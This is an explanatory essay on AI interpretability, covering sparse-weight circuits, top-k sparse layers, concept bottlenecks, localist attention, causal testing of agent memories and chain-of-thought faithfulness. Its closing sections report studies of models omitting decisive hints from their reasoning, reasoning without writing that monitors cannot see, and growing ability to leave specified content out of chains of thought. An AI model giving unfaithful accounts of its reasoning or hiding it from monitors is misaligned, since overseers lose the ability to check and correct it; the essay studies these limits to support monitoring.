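The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

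One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections. An observer can follow it in a few minutes, although a researcher needed about a day to work out each circuit studied closely.

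Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's activation over all the text so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the same list runs to forty tokens, the average drops to 0.05, so we would expect the model to write only one bracket, which is wrong. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model on long lists, and it did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error on new inputs is much stronger evidence for an explanation of the circuit than fitting the examples used to develop it.

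Most of the network is less neatly organized. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and components that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. Some neurons are still polysemantic, and in harder tasks a concept is often spread over a few neurons that also do other work. Someone who started from an arbitrary neuron and didn't know which task to look for would find the bracket circuit hard to trace.

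Sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Much of this gap comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion otherwise. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so they don't form solid blocks. Gao and colleagues think that better software could narrow the gap but never close it. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But when they made a model wider without adding nonzero weights, it became more capable and more readable.

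In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that his team has to train a special model, a downside they accept because the circuits are so clean. The team has also tried to explain ordinary (dense) models by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into a dense model's activity and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to one for a single mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

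### Readable circuits that the model does not use

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of his three tasks, and the difference was less consistent on the third. Several of the circuits he tested were unfaithful.

In one test, he searched for a circuit that would complete "when leo went to the woods" with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The model had no reason to learn this nonsense rule, but a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and other small parts) followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. The search had evidently built the circuit for the nonsense rule from parts that normally do something else.

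Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun has to match the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The complete model couldn't have been relying on this shortcut, because it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. But of the 77 searches that found an accurate circuit, many found one that used only the shortcut. Reading one of those circuits would give someone a simple, clear but wrong account of the model.

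Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. He also switched unneeded parts off completely, whereas OpenAI froze them at their averages. He now thinks freezing might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have had about 100 nodes even for "he" or "she". Some small circuits may be small because they leave out what the model really does, so the 16-fold difference in circuit size is weaker evidence of readability than it appears. The bracket circuit is more convincing because the researchers tested it on the complete model with inputs unlike the original ones.

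### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also study a sparse model without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single nonzero weight to zero and find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short program to recognize such places. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

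To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measure how much of the damage this undoes:

recovery = 1 − (loss with weight restored − normal loss) / (loss with weight removed − normal loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should lower the loss very little, say to 2.09, for a recovery of 0.1. A weight passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. Without the last condition, a weight would pass if its rule always applied.

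| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample of text | Nonzero weights that passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. On the stricter test, sparse training raised the share of readable weights about sixfold, but 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model still failed. Some of these may have a clear purpose that the rules can't express, since a rule can detect nearby words but not, for example, phrases that refer to a person. Weights with a large effect on predictions passed more often, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them did.

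An observer can learn from a rule like this when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. The rules can still reveal distinctions that are missing from a neuron's label. One neuron in OpenAI's model seemed to detect numbers, but the rules for its nine incoming weights separated one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The label "number" was accurate but too coarse to predict how the neuron would respond to 7 and to 700.

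### Eight neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons and leave the weights dense. Each feed-forward layer of their model computes

output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Here x is the layer's input, and V_in and V_out are tables of weights. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers. For each token, a layer computes all 8,192 activations, keeps the eight largest and sets the others to zero. Some sparse autoencoders use the same rule, but they only approximate another network's activity, which leaves part of it unexplained. In this model, the eight neurons produce the layer's entire output.

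To measure how readable the neurons are, the researchers picked 100 at random. A language model described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7 percent for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50 percent. Extra neurons helped a little, but most of the improvement came from allowing only eight to be active.

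Scores like these need some caution, because Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can also fit their descriptions well. The circuits provide separate evidence. For example, the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The model kept 95 percent of that probability with only 11 neurons left on, and 20 percent with only those 11 switched off. Of 15 other prompts, 14 had circuits of 50 neurons or fewer that preserved at least 95 percent of the probability, with a median size of 12.

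To find out what this costs, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits. The loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons in a layer divided by 256, the size of the layer's input, and K is the number allowed to be active. Because both exponents are so small, the loss changes slowly. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises it by about 3 percent, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase.

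The main model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of a fully dense model with 1,024. It has to compute every activation to choose the top eight, but it needs only those eight to produce its output. An efficient program could therefore run these layers with about four times the arithmetic of the dense model's layers, which is far less than the 100-fold to 1,000-fold overhead of sparse weights.

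Limiting how many neurons are active makes each neuron's meaning clearer and shortens the list of neurons behind a prediction, but dense weights still let any neuron affect any later one. Sparse weights limit those connections, which makes the path to a prediction easier to follow.

This model is also far from a useful agent. It learned only from short children's stories, and its neurons respond to things like planning words, loud noises and the moral at the end of a tale. The formula may not hold for models that write software. Very wide layers also waste neurons. Doubling the width to 16,384 raised the share of neurons that almost never became active from 3.5 to 22.9 percent.

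Because they knew the model's true units, Korznikov and colleagues could check how well other methods recovered them. Transcoders recovered the neurons' output directions with an average similarity of 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.465 for autoencoders. The researchers also trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical neuron in the dense layer combined about 150 of the original ones, and one mixed body parts with expressions of time. Compressing a readable computation into fewer neurons was enough to make it hard to read. Cammarata argues that large dense models have enough neurons to avoid this. If so, they might gain less from the top-k rule than these small models did.

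### Layers of named concepts

A neuron in a sparse network still needs a label, and the label may be wrong. A *concept bottleneck model* avoids this by starting with a list of named concepts. Its first part assigns each concept a value from the input, usually between 0 and 1, and its second part predicts the answer from those values alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, with models that graded arthritis in knee X-rays from findings such as bone spurs and identified birds from features such as wing color.

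In symbols, the first part computes c = g(x) and the second y = f(c). When the two parts train together, the loss combines the error in the answer with the errors in the concepts:

loss = answer error + λ × concept errors

The main drawback is that people have to choose the concepts and label them in thousands of examples. In return, a user can correct the model. If the delivery robot gives "child" a value of 0.9 when it sees a doll, its operator can change the value to 0 and see whether the robot still stops. The design also seems to guarantee that the named concepts fully explain the answer, since nothing can affect it without passing through them.

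The weakness is *leakage*, which happens when a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose the robot's bottleneck has only one concept, "child", but its training examples also require it to stop for dogs. The first part could learn these values:

| What the robot sees | Value of "child" | Rounded value | Should it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a child | 0.95 | 1 | yes |
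| a dog | 0.20 | 0 | yes |
| an empty pavement | 0.02 | 0 | no |

The robot passes every test of whether it recognizes children, because only the child's value rounds to 1. But the second part can learn to stop the robot whenever the value is above 0.1. The robot then stops for dogs, and an operator who sees "child: 0.20" will probably conclude that it stopped in case there was a child. The account is complete, in that one number caused the robot to stop, but it fails the meaning test because the 0.20 indicated a dog.

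Rounding the values before they reach the second part would remove this leak, but the robot could no longer tell a dog from an empty pavement and would drive on. The builder could instead train the second part on people's labels, so that it never learns to use a value like 0.20, but that wouldn't help the robot with dogs either. The only remedy is to add "dog" to the list, then whatever else turns out to matter. Plaut and McClelland raised the same difficulty with toast, but here the missing distinction can be hidden inside a unit with a different name.

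An operator can check for leakage by changing the value from 0.20 to 0.02. Both values mean "no child", so if the change makes the robot drive on, the value also encoded information other than whether a child was present.

The problem is worse for language models, which have to choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. A list of concepts such as "sport" and "complaint" would narrow the choice but couldn't determine the exact word. Builders can add unlabelled units alongside the named ones. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Chung-En Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this, and also trains the extra units not to carry information about the named concepts. The extra units let the model write fluent text, but the named concepts no longer give the complete account of its decisions that the bottleneck was meant to provide. An observer would have to check how much of each decision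 came through the unlabelled units, much as she has to check the error terms in an attribution graph.

### Diederich's locality dial

*Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control* (Diederich, 2025), the best-known work that uses the word "localist" for language models, proposes a "locality dial" that would let a user move a model between localist and distributed operation. The dial acts on attention rather than giving each concept its own unit. Attention sets how much information one position in a text receives from another by comparing a *query* computed at the first position with a *key* computed at the second.

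Diederich divides the text into blocks and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + Σ α (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖)

W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights for one block, the bars denote their overall size, and the sum runs over all blocks and attention heads. (The full formula also has a small penalty on the weights that carry the content.) A penalty of this form tends to set whole groups of weights to zero instead of shrinking them all a little. The strengths α control how localist or distributed the network is.

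Diederich proves that under certain conditions almost all attention stays inside the correct block. The important condition is that keys in the correct block match the query better than keys elsewhere by at least a margin δ. A position outside the block then gets at most e^(−δ/τ) times as much attention as the best match inside it, where τ is a temperature that controls how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches. The limit is about two billionths with the settings Diederich suggests for localist operation (δ = 2, τ = 0.1) and 90 percent with the distributed settings (δ = 0.1, τ = 1).

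However, the proof assumes the margin, which concentrates attention with or without the penalty. The hard part is getting a network to learn the margin. It is also unclear how the penalty could remove one block's weights, because a standard transformer uses the same query and key weights at every position.

Diederich's *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025) defines a block as a set of positions in the text, so this method does not give each concept its own unit. If the method worked perfectly, an observer would know which stretch of text the model had looked at, which could help with the path test. But the model's neurons could be as polysemantic as before.

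### What a perplexity of 4.65 measures

Diederich's *AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (2025) describes the first experiment, which used a two-layer model with about 23 million parameters and Wikipedia text divided into blocks of five consecutive tokens. Diederich reports *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 4.65 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 4.65 words.

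The table converts the reported entropy *H* into an equivalent number of equally attended positions, 2^*H*, to show how widely the model spread its attention.

| Dial setting | Attention entropy | Equivalent positions | Perplexity | Correct next words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (localist) | 5.36 bits | 41 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
| 0.8 | 7.01 bits | 129 | 9.81 | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.14 bits | 141 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
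| 0.4 | 7.17 bits | 144 | 4.67 | 84.9% |
| 0.0 (no penalty) | 7.18 bits | 145 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

Diederich presents a dial setting of 0.6 as the best balance between interpretability and performance. Perplexity at 0.6 is 0.01 lower than with no penalty, but results varied by about 0.1 between training runs, so the two are effectively equal. Attention is also spread nearly as widely, over the equivalent of 141 positions instead of 145. The dial had little effect on either measure until 0.8, where perplexity doubled. The two most localized models finished with perplexity just under 10, so some of that jump may come from the rule for ending training early, which depended on perplexity falling below 10.

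The perplexity figures are also suspiciously low. In 2019, OpenAI reported a perplexity of about 18 for the largest GPT-2 on a version of the same corpus. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 on that text, but the model was about 65 times larger than Diederich's.

The entropy figures suggest an explanation. A model that predicts the next word should be able to attend only to the current word and earlier ones, so the first word of a text has one position to attend to, the second has two, and so on. Diederich measured attention on samples of 200 tokens. With this restriction, the average entropy over 200 tokens could be at most 6.23 bits, which would require every word to spread its attention evenly, but the reported average reaches 7.18. Elsewhere the paper gives a sequence length of 64, which would limit entropy to 6 bits even without the restriction. Either the measurements cover longer texts than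 the paper states, or the model could attend to later words.

The paper doesn't describe a mask to hide later words. If the model had no mask, it could have seen the word it was supposed to predict, and its perplexity of 4.65 would partly measure how well it copied that word. The results may still show how the penalty affected this model, but they are poor evidence that ordinary language models can use localist attention with little loss in prediction quality.

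### A second test, with GPT-2

Diederich's *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) avoids several of these problems. It starts from the smallest GPT-2, which can attend only to earlier tokens, and trains it further on a book by Diederich. The penalty now applies directly to attention between blocks. The blocks vary in length, and a new one begins where neighbouring tokens have dissimilar representations.

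The penalty also grows from layer to layer. With the 12 layers numbered from 0 to 11, its strength in layer ℓ is (ℓ/11)^β, so a larger β weakens the penalty in the early layers. In layer 5 the strength is 0.45 if β is 1, but only 0.02 if β is 5. The last column shows what Diederich calls *fidelity*, an estimate of how closely attention follows the blocks.

| Penalty | Perplexity | Increase | Fidelity to blocks |
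|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | | 0.119 |
| β = 5 | 7.87 | 4.0% | 0.194 |
| β = 3 | 7.96 | 5.1% | 0.363 |
| β = 1 | 8.30 | 9.7% | 0.432 |
| Full strength in every layer | 9.27 | 22.4% | 0.509 |

Diederich recommends β = 5 because it sacrifices the least, and argues that its low fidelity is a sign of healthy flexibility. But an observer has little reason to rely on blocks that the model mostly doesn't use. β = 3 seems a better compromise because it achieves more than 60 percent of the largest gain in fidelity with less than a quarter of the largest sacrifice.

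Diederich's own example, a sentence about a neural network that finds something suspicious in a brain scan and sets off a safety alert, shows how weak the recommended setting is. One of the sentence's four blocks is "in the patient's brain scan, triggering an automated", which isn't a concept in any ordinary sense. In the last layer, where the penalty is strongest, the final full stop gives only 18 percent of its attention to its own block and 58 percent to the opening block, "The neural network". Fidelity for this sentence is 0.62 in the first layer, which has no penalty, and 0.31 in the last.

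Neither experiment tested whether people could understand the models better. Diederich trained a separate model for each setting of the dial, so the experiments also did not test its most attractive proposed feature, that a user could change the setting without retraining.

### Light pushes and hard ones

Critics of this approach argue that neural networks are capable partly because they can learn their own concepts, which may not match ours. On this view, light pressure towards readable concepts leaves the network about as messy as before, while heavy pressure removes the freedom that made it capable. Diederich's first experiment fits this argument very closely, since a setting of 0.6 changed almost nothing and 0.8 doubled the perplexity. The extra computation that sparse weights require also fits the point about heavy pressure.

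The top-k model is the best evidence against the dilemma. Its strict limit of eight active neurons out of 8,192 made the neurons much more readable, and the model still matched a dense one, though it had to be eight times wider. Diederich's result with β = 3 also suggests some middle ground, but it concerns attention, not concepts. Both results come from small models, and a restriction that barely hurts performance on children's stories may hurt it far more when a model has to write software or plan a route.

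A restriction's effect on performance may also depend on whether it suits the material. When Diederich used fixed blocks of five tokens with GPT-2, perplexity rose to about 49.5, compared with 7.87 for blocks that followed the text. A builder who knew the right concepts for a task might make a network both more readable and more accurate, but nobody has a list of those concepts for most of what language models do.

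Defenders of sparse weights reply that the 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in compute comes from a first attempt, which focused on getting the method to work at all. They also argue that a readable model would be useful even if it were far less capable than the leading ones, because researchers could study its mechanisms and look for them in stronger models. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3. Such models would be more useful for science than for explaining what a current agent did.

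For that purpose, their more practical proposal is to train a sparse model, with bridges to a leading dense one, on a narrow but important range of behavior such as deception or refusal. The agent would keep its dense network, and the builder would use a sparse model only where an explanation matters most. An observer would then have to check that the sparse model computes its answers in the same way as the network that controls the agent. So far, the bridges have passed only two small tests of this, both on Python code.

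## Whether a readable memory shows why an agent acted

Most current agents combine the two kinds of design. A language model, which uses distributed representations, makes the decisions, and a separate store holds notes, facts and past events in ordinary words. When the agent acts, a log can list every note it retrieved. This log looks much like a Soar trace, but it covers only the agent's memory and not how the language model reached its decision.

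### What language agents took from older architectures

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes this design in terms borrowed from Soar. Working memory holds the agent's current situation. Long-term memory consists of *episodic* memory for past events, *semantic* memory for facts, and *procedural* memory for how to act. The agent repeatedly retrieves memories, reasons about what to do, acts, and observes the result.

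In Soar, procedural memory consists of if-then rules. In a language agent, much of it is in the model's weights. Sumers and colleagues compare the two by treating a language model as a set of probabilistic rules, each of which continues a prompt X with Y with probability P(Y | X). One of their examples of an ordinary rule turns on a furnace if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off. Someone who sees the furnace come on can look up the rule responsible. A language model with the same instruction in its prompt will probably turn on the furnace too, but the prompt doesn't show that the instruction was the reason. Sumers and colleagues call this opaqueness the main disadvantage of language models compared with rules.

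By July 2026, Fan and Lan had compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialized systems (*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, 2026). Memory stores, tools and action loops were widespread, though often because designers had arrived at similar ideas independently. The mechanisms that control them had carried over less evenly. Some newer systems learn from results which memories to keep, but none of those reviewed had a single rule, like ACT-R's, that linked a memory's activation to how fast the agent retrieves it and how useful the resulting action is. None had Soar's full sequence either, in which an impasse opens a substate and the solution becomes a new rule. One person classified the systems and the results are provisional, so these gaps may be smaller than they appear.

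The missing parts are also the ones that made the older agents easy to explain, and a searchable store of notes doesn't replace them.

### One entry, several concepts

A store of notes is localist in that each note has its own address. A programmer can read, change or delete one note without disturbing the others, which was not possible in Hinton and colleagues' 1986 network.

A note can contain several concepts. An office's purchasing agent might have a note that reads, "Maria wants to approve anything over £200, is saving for new desks, and was unhappy with Norwood's last delivery." Such a note is still much easier to read than a polysemantic neuron because all of its meanings are written out, but the reader can't tell which of them the model used. A single concept can also be spread across many notes, as when what the agent knows about the budget is in a dozen of them.

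The search for notes is often distributed as well. ReasoningBank is one of four memory systems that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. Each of its entries has a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. A neural network turns the current task and each entry into a list of numbers, and the agent retrieves the three entries whose lists, treated as vectors, are closest in direction to the task's. A log could record that an entry scored 0.83, but it couldn't show what the entry and the task had in common, because the individual numbers have no labels. In the ACT-R example, by contrast, an observer could see that "Sunday" had added 1.5.

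### A declined purchase

Suppose someone asks the purchasing agent to order a £240 chair from a supplier called Norwood. The agent retrieves three notes and declines.

| Note | Text |
|---|---|
| 12 | Maria must approve any purchase over £200. |
| 31 | Norwood delivered our last order three weeks late. |
| 47 | There is £200 left in this quarter's furniture budget. |

The log proves that the prompt contained these three notes, word for word. If the agent's memory can reach the model only through the prompt, the log also proves that no other note influenced the decision directly.

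The log doesn't prove which note changed the decision, since each is a plausible reason to decline. If the agent explains that the chair is "over the £200 limit", that fits both note 12 and note 47. The log also doesn't show how the model read a note. Note 12 is a reason to ask Maria, but the model may have misread it as a ban. Or the notes may have made no difference, because this model is reluctant to spend other people's money anyway.

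The notes mostly pass the meaning test. The log lists everything the memory supplied, but it fails the path test because it doesn't record what the model's weights contributed to the decision.

### Deleting a note and running the agent again

An observer can partly trace how an agent's notes led to its action by removing one note from the prompt, keeping everything else the same, and running the agent again. She needs to do this several times because a language model's output is usually partly random. If the agent declines a purchase nine times in ten regardless of its notes, about one rerun in ten will still end in a purchase, and that rerun alone would wrongly suggest that the removed note caused the refusal.

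Suppose she runs each version 20 times and gets these results:

| Notes in the prompt | Times the agent declined |
|---|---|
| All three | 19 |
| Without 12 (approval) | 18 |
| Without 31 (late delivery) | 19 |
| Without 47 (budget) | 18 |
| Without 12 and 47 | 3 |

The approval note and the budget note are each enough to make the agent decline, so removing any one note makes almost no difference. An observer who removed notes only one at a time would wrongly conclude that they didn't matter. Overlapping neurons in a trained network cause the same problem, but here it is easy to avoid because three notes have only eight combinations, and testing them all takes 160 runs.

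She can find out how the model interpreted a note by changing it. With the budget note removed, she could add to note 12 that Maria approved this chair on Monday. If the agent still declines, it is probably treating £200 as an absolute limit.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, put this test in a formula. The effect of a memory *m* is the average outcome with it in the store minus the average outcome without it, and for a given request this equals

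effect of *m* = (probability that the agent retrieves *m*) × (effect of *m* once retrieved)

The second factor compares a prompt that contains *m* with one in which the next-best memory replaces it. This replacement can mislead an observer who deletes notes from the store instead of the prompt. Suppose the agent always retrieves three notes, and the fourth-best match is note 58, which records that Maria has approved the chair and will pay for it from another budget. If the observer deletes note 31 from the store, note 58 takes its place in the prompt and the agent buys the chair. The observer might then wrongly blame the refusal on Norwood's late delivery.

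Note 58 also illustrates the first factor. The agent never retrieved the note, so deleting it changes nothing and its measured effect is zero. Yet the agent would have bought the chair if it had seen the note. A zero can therefore mean either that a note is useless or that the search failed to find it, and the log of retrieved notes looks the same in both cases.

Such failures are common. Behnam and Wang used two sets of questions about long conversations, and they knew which memories each answer required. The agent never retrieved 54 percent of the required memories on one set and 67 percent on the other, so this kind of test could not measure their effect. In Mem0, a memory system already in use, the typical missed memory ranked 139th out of 291.

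Their remedy is to reserve a few places in the prompt for memories chosen at random, so that each one gets tested. This raised the score for identifying the required memories from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they estimated each memory's effect on a single question, the score was 0.78. But no way of averaging a memory's effects over past questions predicted how useful it would be for a new question. An observer who wants to know whether note 12 influenced a decision therefore has to test it on that decision rather than rely on an earlier test.

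Sometimes the action itself shows that the agent used a memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) has a rubric for judging whether records of past runs affected what an agent did next. One kind of evidence in the rubric is an action based on information that only the record supplied. If Maria's extension number appears in just one note and the agent dials it, the agent used that note. A refusal contains no such detail, so the purchase example still needs the reruns.

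### Agents that ignore their own summaries

Zhao and colleagues applied this kind of test to whole memory systems. All of the systems keep condensed lessons from past attempts, and some also keep raw, step-by-step records of how the agent completed earlier tasks. The researchers altered one kind of memory at a time and measured how often the agents still succeeded at tasks such as online shopping, simulated household chores and answering science questions.

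Researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled the steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied or garbled the lessons, replaced them with rows of symbols, or swapped in irrelevant statements. In one case, they replaced advice about checking names in confusing search results with "Literature contains various genres and styles."

Damaging the raw records usually made the agents much less successful, whereas damaging the lessons usually made little difference. The result was similar in ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, so the presence of raw records doesn't explain why damaging the lessons had so little effect. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons completely lowered success on web tasks, but garbling them or replacing them with symbols had little effect. The agent seemed to benefit from having a block of text in that place, almost regardless of what the text said,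 although someone reading the log would naturally have credited the advice.

Larger models succeeded more often but did not depend on the lessons any more than smaller ones did. The pattern also held for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, although stronger models have come out since.

On some tasks, neither kind of memory mattered much. Qwen3-32B answered 100 questions from each of two sets that require several steps of reasoning:

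| Memory | Correct on 2WikiMultiHopQA | Correct on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62 | 48 |
| Raw records altered (three ways) | 63 to 65 | 43 to 47 |
| Lessons altered (four ways) | 63 to 65 | 44 to 47 |

With only 100 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues think the model already had enough knowledge to answer without help. They also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the model's output, and found that the lessons had little influence in any layer. In later layers, the agent's record of its current attempt had the most influence.

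However, if a lesson makes an agent succeed on five tasks and fail on five others, its average success rate doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues found runs in which an agent succeeded without the lessons and failed with them, so the lessons probably changed its actions in those runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping tasks, 45 percent of these failures came from pursuing a goal that the lessons suggested instead of the user's. Another 32 percent came from trusting assumptions that didn't fit the web page, and the rest came from jumping to conclusions. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a model may confidently use a retrieved memory it should have ignored.

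The experiment is therefore strong evidence that we can't assume an agent followed a lesson just because the log lists it. But it doesn't show that a particular lesson had no effect on a particular decision.

### Whether written reasoning gives the reason

Many agents also write out a chain of thought before acting, but the model generates this text too, and it may not match what determined the answer. If the purchasing agent wrote, "The budget has only £200 left, so I can't order this," the observer would still need to test that explanation by deleting the budget entry from the memory.

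In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. They cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the final answer changed. On most of their tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

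In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used prompts with nothing planted in them. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then asked the reverse, and looked for cases where a model answered yes to both or no to both with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this on 13 percent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 0.04 percent when it reasoned at length.

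The same Claude model looks unreliable in one experiment and almost perfect in the other because the two measure different failures. A model can be consistent and still leave out a hint that swayed it. The hint experiment is closer to the purchase case. The observer could start with a version of the request that the agent accepts, add the budget note and see whether the agent now declines. If it does, and its reasoning mentions only Norwood's late delivery, the reasoning has left out the budget note that caused it to decline.

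### Reasoning that the model does not write down

The *Technical primer* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening in leading models, some faster than the institute had expected.

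One of these properties is how much a model has to write down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary of the institute's findings published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the models took.

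A person can decide whether to buy a chair from three notes in less than a minute. A model that can solve mathematics problems that take a person 40 minutes, without writing anything down, can certainly make that decision the same way. Its written reasons may be correct, but it didn't need them to decide. For a task well beyond what it can do unaided, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Written reasoning should therefore be a better record of a long calculation than of a quick judgement, and the range of decisions that models can make without writing is growing.

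Models are also getting better at controlling this text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little ability to control what appears in their reasoning. By December, according to 凤凰网, the institute had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. If the purchasing agent's reasoning doesn't mention the budget, that is now slightly weaker evidence that the budget didn't matter.

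Part of this change comes from how developers make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied what affects a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and its ability to control what the chain of thought contains. Models with lower perplexity after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, were better at reasoning without writing. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

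Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid this effect while making better models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what the models can do without writing out their reasoning.

Later training may counteract some of it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output, as measured by *mutual information*:

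I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose the purchasing agent declines half of all requests, so its decision is uncertain by 1 bit. If someone who has read its reasoning can predict the decision with 90 percent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so reading the reasoning has reduced the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less informative, and the method improved their monitorability. In models without that problem, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

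These results are encouraging for predicting what an agent will do, but they help less in finding out why. "Norwood delivers late, so I will decline" predicts a refusal perfectly, even if the agent is declining because of the budget. A model could score well on mutual information even when the note it cites isn't the reason it acted.

### What a partial record is good for

People who defend reading chains of thought mostly accept these limits. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, acknowledge that the method will miss some misbehavior and may be fragile. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods. The case for readable memories is similar but somewhat stronger, because an observer can edit a memory and test the result without knowing anything about how the model works.

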